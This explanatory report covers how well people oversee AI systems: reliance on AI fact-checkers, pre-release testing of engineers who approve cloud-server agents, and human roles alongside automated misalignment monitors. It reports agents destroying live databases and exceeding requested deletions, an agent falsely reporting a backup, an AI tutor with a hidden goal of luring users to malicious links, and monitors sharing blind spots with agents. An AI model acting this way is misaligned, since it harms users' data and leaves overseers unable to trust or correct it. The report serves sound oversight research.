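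### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance can be measured directly if researchers know the right answer to each case. They split the cases by whether the AI was right and count the reviewers' mistakes in each group:

- under-reliance rate = cases where the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong ÷ all cases where the AI is right
- over-reliance rate = cases where the AI is wrong and the reviewer is wrong ÷ all cases where the AI is wrong

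Reviewers also make mistakes without the AI's help, so each rate needs to be compared with the rate for people who didn't see its output. Suppose that, on cases the AI gets wrong, reviewers misjudge 40% when working alone and 55% when they can see its verdict. Seeing the verdict accounts for about 15 percentage points, and the other 40 reflect how hard the cases are.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

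*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind staff, describes designing help for raters as a human-computer interaction problem and warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, the team Bridgers had introduced in 2024, tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the right answer.

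The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 24 of 40 remaining runs, the confidence was 60%.

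The AI fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people who rated the sentences without help, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, were right 75.1% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 80.6% or 84.7% of the time (the paper gives both figures), still less often than the AI.

But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. They were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The team therefore combined the two, using people's majority verdicts for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest. In a further experiment, people also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected.

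| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy | Approximate errors among 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, without help | 75.1% | 478 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people judging the 280 low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with evidence shown to the people | 91.3% | 167 |

### What happened when raters saw the AI's verdict

The team chose that display after comparing ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 raters. One group worked without help. Eight groups saw different selections from the fact-checker's output, which included search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and the confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. Everyone who saw AI output also saw warnings that it could be misleading.

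The table shows three of the conditions, for the 280 difficult sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

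Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Their under-reliance rate was about 14%, compared with 29% for people working alone, but their over-reliance rate was about 55%, compared with 39%. Evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quoted evidence may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion.

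Lee and See recommend teaching operators how reliable a machine is. The confidence score was fairly accurate, but raters who saw it next to a verdict still over-relied on the AI. Even when the team offered a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people working alone.

Raters who saw only search results, or the two opposing arguments, did about as well as people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong. They may have ignored the material, especially the opposing arguments, which had twice as much text as any other display.

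The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is better established than the overall benefit of showing evidence. The harm was large and would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < .001). The evidence display's overall advantage over no help was less certain (p = .023). With nine displays compared, there was nearly a one in five chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them made any difference. People also weren't significantly more accurate overall with the evidence display than with the one showing reasoning and verdicts.

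### Practised raters needed less help

The team later ran more experiments with raters from the same pool, many of whom had more practice by then. Without help, they were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 difficult ones. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Practised raters can perhaps find the evidence themselves, so the display mainly adds an opinion that is wrong two times in five.

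Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably also came from practice, because people from all the earlier experiments could take part in the one that produced the 91.3% result. In the later wave, the combination of AI and people scored 90.3% without any help for the people and 90.5% with evidence.

### Crowd workers, one task and honest mistakes

The raters were crowd workers the team hadn't selected for fact-checking skill. An experienced engineer reviewing code may respond to AI advice more like the practised raters, or differently from both groups. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to make a method look better than it would on new data.

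What reviewers need to see also depends on the task. A reader can often check a factual sentence against a two-line quotation, but no single quotation shows whether a long series of commands is safe. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied 208 crowd workers who used a different AI fact-checker and named evidence as the most useful information in every condition. This supports the emphasis on evidence, but it is another fact-checking study, so the result may not apply to reviewing commands.

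Most importantly for AI safety, nobody designed the fact-checker's errors to mislead. Software checked that the fact-checker's quotations came from the web pages it cited, but an AI system trying to hide something could pass that check with genuine but unrepresentative quotations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave a claim little support. The evidence reviewers see about an AI agent should therefore come from a source the agent doesn't control. For example, a list of files that a command will delete is more trustworthy if the operating system produces it than if the agent does.

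### A test on 1,886 tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a much wider range of work. Its 1,886 tasks covered specialist knowledge, factual questions, reasoning about long documents and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. Rishub Jain led both this project and the Google DeepMind study, so it isn't a fully independent check. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the 420 people who worked without help were again recruited online.

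On the 952 tasks in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them was right 69.3% of the time, which is about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an improvement that small, so we can't tell from it whether the gain was real.

The gain was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the tasks, and because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which tasks those were. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so low confidence was useless for choosing which cases to send to people.

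There may be better ways to choose what reviewers are shown. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. People tended to catch attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI reviewer caught technical threats such as the links. The number of cases was small, but Xu and colleagues suggest sending each kind of threat to whichever of the two recognises it better.

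They also tested two kinds of help on tasks where the AI had low confidence. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, a rise that could have been chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It isn't over-reliance by the Google DeepMind team's measure, because people who saw the AI's suggestions did no worse on the cases it got wrong than people working alone. Some of them would presumably have reached the same wrong answer without help. The suggestions didn't make people good at catching the AI's mistakes, but there is no clear evidence that they made people worse at it.

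The other method had the AI break each task into smaller questions and ask people only about those it was unsure of. This helped with questions that needed several separate facts, but every answer on the deception tasks was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the conversation's apparent topic, and did not ask anyone whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Someone sorting alerts who sees only a monitor's summary could miss a problem in the same way.

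### What earlier experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks where people alone outperformed AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested much weaker systems than today's, and the average is now mainly of historical interest.

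Both newer studies fit the finding about who is better alone. Google DeepMind's combination worked because people judged the sentences on which they did better than the AI. Xu and colleagues' combination gained little because people did better than the AI on few tasks, and the researchers had no good way to find those tasks. In both studies, showing people the AI's answers helped mainly when those answers were right.

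Many of the older experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. AI explanations were associated with better joint results when people found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. This is only a correlation across studies, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback experimentally. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. With feedback, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong did so 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

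Reviewers of AI agents seldom find out whether an approval was right, but planted cases could give them some of this feedback.

### Showing evidence before verdicts

The first change these studies support is letting reviewers see the evidence and form a judgement before they see the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested showing evidence with no verdict at all, so the order is partly an inference. They cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide before seeing it.

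What counts as evidence depends on the job:

- **Approving actions.** An agent's description of a command as "cleaning up temporary files" is a kind of verdict. The prompt should first list the files that the command would delete.
- **Rating outputs.** The relevant quotations should be on the screen. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on an AI system's sources only 22–28% of the time.
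- **Sorting alerts.** The alert itself tells the sorter that the monitor found something suspicious. The company can still hide the severity score and explanation until the sorter has made a first judgement. It could also mix in some actions that the monitor didn't flag, so that being in the queue says less about whether an action is dangerous.

The question reviewers are asked matters as well as the evidence they are shown. When Warren and colleagues piloted their study, they asked participants whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted participants to evaluate the AI, so they had them choose between using its prediction and doing more research. A lab that wants an independent judgement should ask reviewers "Is this action safe?" before "Do you agree with the monitor?"

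Every form of help in the Google DeepMind experiments also slowed raters down, so a company's alert budget would have to allow for the extra reading time.

### Routing cases by measured confidence

A lab should send people the cases where tests show people are more accurate than the AI. The AI's low confidence is a reasonable way to find these cases only if the lab has checked, for each kind of failure, that the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low. The lab should choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases and measure the gain on another. It also has to check that people do well on the cases it sends them, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands the classifier missed.

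Even with a good confidence score, reviewers will miss the AI's confident mistakes if they are shown only the cases it is unsure of. In the Google DeepMind experiment, about 125 of the roughly 170 remaining errors were in sentences that no person had judged because the AI was sure of them. A lab could have people review a random sample of confident cases to learn at least how often such mistakes occur and whether they have anything in common.

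### Retesting when reviewers or models change

Google DeepMind's best display stopped helping once raters had more practice, although the fact-checker hadn't changed. A display could also stop helping if a new model makes different mistakes. A lab should repeat the comparison after a major model update and as its reviewers gain experience, and always include a group that works without help.

Such tests needn't be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overall accuracy from 74% to 70%, a lab would need about 1,900 ratings per display, or nearly 150 hours of work at the speed of Google DeepMind's raters. The most important failure, a display that makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, is easier to detect. If a new display reduced accuracy on those mistakes from 61.5% to 45%, about 140 ratings of them per display would give the same chance of detecting the drop. Both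 figures assume that ratings are independent, so a lab that collects many from each person would need somewhat more. The lab would also have to mix the mistakes with cases where the AI is right, or reviewers would soon learn to distrust all of its output.

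## How could human oversight of an AI agent be tested before release?

The developer of an AI agent could test the people who will supervise it much as a pump maker tests nurses. Suppose the agent manages the servers that a company rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). It can add servers, change their settings and delete them. An engineer at the company can approve each change, correct it or stop the agent. Real agents have already caused the kinds of accidents that the test should include.

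### How agents have destroyed live systems

The engineer Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using Claude Code to clean up servers he believed were newly created. The agent proposed a command called "terraform destroy", which removes everything the tool Terraform has on record, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. Then a course website went down, and he found that the database and the rest of the live system had been deleted. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete. Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots were deleted too. The agent had given a plausible reason for the command, but Grigorev needed a list of what it would delete.

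An AI agent can sometimes act before anyone has a chance to object. In December 2025 an AWS system was down for 13 hours after Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, set out to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Amazon blamed user error. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

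### What the engineer has to do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers oversee agents in at least four ways. They set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor its work and review the result. A task analysis of the server engineer's job can follow the same order.

| Stage | Notice | Understand | Decide and do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
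| Setting limits | Which systems the agent's login opens | Whether customers depend on any of them | Remove access the agent doesn't need | No limit |
| Agreeing a plan | Steps that delete or replace something | Whether the job requires them | Accept, change or reject the plan | The agent waits |
| Approving a command | The exact servers and data it affects | Whether they are live, and whether a backup exists | Approve, correct or refuse | The agent waits, but so does the project |
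| Monitoring | Deletions nobody expected | Whether they are still going on | Stop the agent and cancel its login | Possibly seconds |
| Reviewing the result | Missing data or a broken website | What changed, and in what order | Restore the last good version | Minutes, while customers wait |

As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. For example, a person may approve a sensible plan to "delete the duplicate servers," and the agent may then carry it out on the wrong account.

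Correcting a command is harder than refusing it, because the engineer has to know the right setting as well as recognise the wrong one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AWS's Bedrock Agents has a separate option for each. One asks the user for a simple confirmation, and the other hands over control so the user can change the details.

A person may be unable to stop the agent in time. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a deletion that took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alleged case. An engineer who needed 20 seconds to notice the problem and press stop would have saved nothing in the first case and about four fifths of the files in the second, assuming a steady rate of deletion. The developer should therefore change the design before testing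 anyone, for instance by keeping deleted data recoverable for a day.

### Use errors and critical tasks

The next step is to list the mistakes an engineer could make at each stage and what each could lead to.

| Use error | Possible consequence | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent a login that also opens the live system | The agent changes it without asking | Yes |
| Approves a deletion that includes the live database | The website fails and customers' records disappear | Yes |
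| Corrects a server's name but leaves the wrong account | The command runs on somebody else's system | Yes |
| Believes the agent's message that a backup exists | A later mistake becomes permanent | Yes |
| Stops the agent but leaves its login active | Commands already in the queue continue the damage | Yes |
| Refuses an urgent security update | Attackers get in through a known flaw | Yes |
| Approves a larger server than necessary | The bill is higher until somebody notices | No |

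As with medical devices, which tasks are critical depends on how severe the possible harm is. The list includes the security update because an engineer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Why confidence and activity shouldn't count as a pass

The developer also has to decide what counts as success. *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, separates three things that a test could measure:

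- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check, such as reading code, running tests or asking the agent questions.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find the problem and fix it.

In the study, 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

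The researchers had usable results for 71 of the tasks with hidden defects, and traced how far participants got in each.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
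| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 (39%). A developer who counted any extra check as a pass would have reported a 92% pass rate.

Participants' confidence was no better as a measure. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 for all six tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

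Only effective oversight should count as a pass, because it is the only one of the three that determines whether the company loses its database. The other measures can help explain a failure. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went to repairing it. They also tended to rate themselves as more thorough when they caught a defect. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures.

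The 39% applies to short, low-stakes programming tasks and the particular defects the researchers chose. A test with only the billing defect would have produced a catch rate of 75%, and one with only a defect in merging class times would have produced 8%. The server test therefore needs several kinds of fault.

### The validation test

The developer could build a copy of a typical company's servers, with simulated customers, so that no real systems or customers are at risk. Participants should include both server specialists and programmers who manage servers only occasionally. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though the study included very few of either.

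After ordinary training and a break, each participant supervises the agent for half a day and sees about 100 requests. Five of them contain planted faults:

- A command to clean up duplicate servers also covers the live database, as in Grigorev's accident.
- The agent treats the live system as a test system. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 did this and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.
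- A change meant to give one office access to the database opens it to the whole internet.
- The agent reports a successful backup, but the log shows that it failed.
- The agent starts a series of small deletions that it has standing permission to make, then goes beyond what the engineer asked for.

Each fault also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a clean-up command that really deletes only duplicates. Otherwise participants could pass by refusing every deletion.

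Tests should vary the order of faulty and correct tasks, because catching one fault may make people more alert to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

| Critical task | What the participant must achieve |
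|---|---|
| Limiting access | The agent's login can't open systems it doesn't need |
| Refusing a harmful deletion | The live database is intact at the end of the session |
| Correcting a command | The change reaches the right servers with the right settings |
| Checking a backup | No deletion goes ahead until a working backup exists |
| Stopping the agent | The agent stops and loses its login before it deletes anything live |
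| Allowing necessary work | The security update goes in, and the participant refuses no more than 5% of harmless requests |

The first round needs about 15 people from each group. The design passes if no participant fails a critical task because of a flaw the developer could fix. After any failure, an interviewer asks the participant what happened, and the developer changes the design and repeats the test.

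Fifteen people are too few to show how often engineers will make a mistake. For the worst, irreversible harms, the developer could run a second round with 100 people from each group, and pass the design if no more than four in each group approve the deletion of the live database. That would show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate for this fault is below 10%. A design with a true miss rate of 2% in both groups would pass about 90% of the time. The 10% limit is only an example, and a company with no other safeguard should set a stricter one. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, which would be far too many to pass.

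*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends measuring the quality of people's interventions, the time they take, their cognitive load and how well they recover from a failure. Time and cognitive load are useful for choosing between two designs that both pass.

A checklist is an alternative to testing with people. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give the example of checking whether the system has a stop button. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds could pass that check, even though a person might not have time to press the button. Langer and colleagues also warn that tests with people are expensive, need expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and may not apply to other settings, so they suggest combining the two approaches. For the server agent, a checklist is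 enough to establish whether backups are out of the agent's reach, but finding out whether engineers recognise a dangerous deletion requires a test.

### Finding out why people failed

Gaube and colleagues set out five conditions for effective oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervening. The conditions suit the interviews well because each one needs a different remedy when it isn't met.

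| Condition | Question in the server example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the screen say which servers are live? | Add the missing fact |
| The person detects it | Did the engineer notice it among 40 other lines? | Move it to the top and remove clutter |
| The person interprets it correctly | Did they understand what "destroy" would remove? | List the consequences, or train people |
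| The person is able to act | Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to refuse? | Change permissions or responsibilities |
| An intervention is feasible | Can any action still prevent the harm? | Add a delay or a way to undo it |

Grigorev read the proposal but misjudged what it would do, so urging him to read more carefully might not have helped. In the nine-second deletion, even an alert engineer would have had almost no time to intervene.

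Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. One person may watch individual actions in real time, while others look for patterns across many cases or enforce legal and contractual duties. If the agent keeps choosing the wrong account, the engineer who refuses each request needs a way to tell the developer, who can fix the cause.

They turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. These paper exercises show that the template can uncover gaps in a plan, but not that people who use it catch more errors.

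### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many possible remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their interface proposals include making users stop and think before important decisions, and limiting what the agent can do without approval. Their organisational proposals include breaks, training and separate roles. The position paper doesn't test any of these remedies, but other researchers have tested some.

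*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a new review screen. The screen listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged the agent's answers with this screen and with the original one. With the new screen, they found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Even so, a developer that tested only speed and user satisfaction could easily have released the new screen as a safety improvement.

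| Proposal | In the server example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | The engineer lists the servers that are safe to delete first | Tested in other tasks, where people followed less bad advice |
| Set limits on what the agent can do alone | It can resize servers but must ask before deleting one | Partly tested. Rules written by users did worse than approving every action in the study by Yan |
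| Check actions automatically first | Software blocks the deletion of any server customers are using | Tested by Anthropic, with much better results than human approval |
| Highlight what matters for the decision | The screen lists requirements and assumptions | Tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, with faster but not clearly better decisions |
| Plant known errors | A harmless imitation of a bad deletion appears now and then | Tested in visual search, but apparently not as a remedy for people overseeing agents |
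| Schedule breaks and rotate staff | Engineers alternate between approvals and other work | Breaks tested in vigilance experiments, but apparently neither tested with agents |
| Ask a question at risky moments | "What evidence would change your mind?" | Apparently untested with agents |
| Separate the roles | Someone who doesn't benefit from the change approves it | Apparently untested with agents |
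| Track whether people seek more evidence when stakes rise | The system records whether the engineer opens the log | Untested new proposal |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as people tire | The company checks for more confident summaries late in a shift | Untested new proposal |

*Looks Fine to Me* gives a reason to doubt the proposal to track evidence-seeking. Participants had made extra checks in 37 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, so a record of checks could falsely reassure a company. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that tracking people's behaviour is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being informative once people try to score well on it. If the company rewarded longer reviews, for example, engineers could leave requests open without reviewing them.

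### What doesn't carry over from medical devices

An infusion pump may stay much the same for years, while the model behind an agent can change every few weeks. Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat its tests. Two groups of 100 people for half a day each would take about 800 hours, which is too much for every update. A more practical policy would depend on what had changed:

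- **The model changes.** The developer first runs the new model on a standard set of server tasks, without human participants. If the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as before, a small retest may be enough. If it makes a new kind, the developer plants that mistake in a new test.
- **The interface changes.** About 15 people from each affected group repeat the critical tasks that use the new screen.
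- **The error pattern changes in use.** Accident reports or the agent's logs reveal a fault that the test didn't include, and the developer adds it.

The developer should also repeat the full test at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, because small changes can add up, as they did with Patriot and the 737 MAX.

Users and tasks are also much more varied. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure before release, because agents are meant to be flexible. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it works. But a developer can test the oversight roles that recur across many uses, such as approving an irreversible deletion, letting data leave the company or stopping a running agent. An engineer approving a deletion has a similar role whatever kind of business owns the servers. Each role still needs its own test, and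 the developer could require a second approval for roles it hasn't tested yet.

The test also has to use the settings that people choose in practice. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 30.8% of respondents review an agent's changes step by step. A good result with every approval switched on is weak evidence about users who have switched most of them off. The developer could test the common settings separately, or prevent users from turning off approval for the critical tasks.

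Even a test with 100 participants can't reveal most rare failures, but the developer can keep collecting evidence after release. If 500 customers agreed to receive one harmless planted request a month, the developer would have 6,000 results after a year. If their engineers missed 1% of the planted requests, the estimated miss rate would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point, or somewhat less precise if the same engineers answered many of the requests.

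Planted requests can't measure how people respond to failures nobody has thought of. The company has to limit the damage from those failures in advance, for example by keeping backups that the agent's login can't access.

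## If AI reviewers catch more errors than people, what can human factors add?

A lab could reasonably decide that improving its human reviewers is a waste of money. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands while paid testers stopped 13.6%, and Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker was more accurate than the people who rated the same sentences. A better classifier helps every user, whereas each human reviewer needs training, breaks and a manageable queue. The gap will probably widen, since models improve every few months while human attention stays the same. Keeping a person in the process may even do harm if it gives managers false confidence.

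This objection is largely right about routine actions, and human factors engineers have little reason to resist it. Function allocation can favour the machine, and a team that studied approval prompts and recommended removing most of them would have done its job well. But the objection also assumes that people's performance stops mattering once machines review routine actions.

### The work that automation leaves behind

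OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal monitoring, followed by "human response". The automated layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People in such a system decide how suspicious an action must be before the system reacts, judge the cases that reach them and respond to incidents, but they no longer read ordinary actions.

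The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of change in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers of industrial plants automated tasks because they considered the operators unreliable. The operators were left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and an understanding of the plant's current state, which is hard to gain quickly. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors would never have that experience. She added that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators got the least practice.

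Later experiments support her. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 of them in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better while the system worked, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the system failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A monitor that ranks alerts for a person to read only analyses information, while Claude Code's automated check decides whether an action goes ahead. These experiments predate AI agents, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

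**Setting thresholds.** An engineer who approves a bad command makes one mistake, but an engineer who sets a bad threshold repeats it in every session. Suppose a monitor estimates that an action has a probability *p* of being harmful. If the harm would cost *H* and a needless block would cost *B*, blocking is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means when

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

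If a needless block wastes five minutes and losing a live database would mean 500 hours of work, the monitor should block any action with more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of destroying the database. For a file that takes 45 minutes to restore, the threshold is 1 in 10. A model can estimate the probability, but somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how bad it would be. That person needs to know what real cases look like but no longer reads them as part of the job. A threshold set too lax gives no obvious warning, because it produces a short queue and few complaints. A human factors engineer might have whoever sets the threshold read a random sample of allowed and blocked actions every month.

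If machines settle the easy cases and escalate the ambiguous ones, human reviewers have to judge those without having seen the hundreds of ordinary cases that would show them what normal behaviour looks like. They also come to each case late, often with a machine's summary of what happened. The company could mix ordinary cases into their queue to keep them in practice, even though a machine could handle those cases more cheaply.

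Incident responders may need to shut down a service or cancel an agent's login only once or twice a year, so they get little practice. Airlines deal with a similar problem by having pilots practise emergencies in simulators. If ten responders at a lab each spent four hours a month on drills, the total would be 480 hours a year. The drills would be most useful if responders sometimes had to work without the automated investigator, since an incident might involve the model the investigator runs on.

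### How strong is the evidence of skill loss?

Bainbridge's argument depends partly on people losing skills they don't use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* gathers recent evidence that this happens to people who work with AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite studies that link long-term use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and "intuition rust", a gradual loss of professional instinct. They worry especially about beginners, who may never develop the expertise to oversee an agent. Experts also rely too much on AI, particularly just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

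The evidence is of mixed quality. One study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays, but that doesn't show they had become worse at spotting mistakes. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts. One described having to "babysit the outputs", which conveys boredom but doesn't measure skill.

Some of what looks like skill loss may also be missing context. Developers who supervise coding agents can become "cognitively distant" from the code and then struggle to fix even simple problems. They may be as capable as ever but not know how this particular program works. If so, a clear account of what the agent has changed would help them more than a training course, though engineers who have forgotten how to debug would need practice.

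An experiment could distinguish faded skills from unfamiliarity with the code. A company could randomly assign some engineers to spend one day a week programming without an agent, while others used agents all the time. After six months, both groups would look for planted faults in programs that neither had seen before. If the group that always used agents found fewer faults, that would suggest its skills had faded, since the code would be equally unfamiliar to everyone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular unassisted practice, partly so that a company keeps people who understand the work well enough to oversee it.

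They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Anthropic's experienced users had already changed how they supervised Claude Code, although nobody knows whether they became better at catching its mistakes.

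Skill loss is also an awkward argument for keeping people in routine review, because if reviewers get worse as they rely more on AI, a lab could conclude that it should replace them sooner. The argument is stronger for the jobs that remain after automation, since a lab that expects people to handle rare emergencies has to maintain their skills.

### Do machine reviewers miss the same things?

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that developers often build AI monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside the labs. A monitor and an agent that learned from similar data may have similar weaknesses. If the agent doesn't recognise that a command is dangerous, a monitor built from the same model might not recognise it either.

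A second machine reviewer would be much less useful than its accuracy suggests if it shared the first one's weaknesses. Suppose the first reviewer misses 110 of 1,000 dangerous commands, 80 because they are of a type that all similar models miss and 30 through random slips. A second reviewer of the same kind would catch about 29 of the 30 slips and none of the 80. A person who caught only 27% of dangerous commands, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, would catch about 30 of the 110, and so would be just as useful as a second check despite being a far worse reviewer overall.

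Whether people's mistakes really differ from an AI's has to be measured. Jain and colleagues found that people's mistakes in fact-checking were partly independent of the AI's, which they give as one reason that combining the two worked. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Jain and colleagues also cite a study in which CriticGPT, an AI system that points out flaws in another model's work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

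Another machine might also do the job of the person in the example. A monitor from another company, or one that reads different information, might cost less than the person and still make mistakes different enough from the first reviewer's. A lab should compare the person and the monitors by how many of the first reviewer's misses each one catches.

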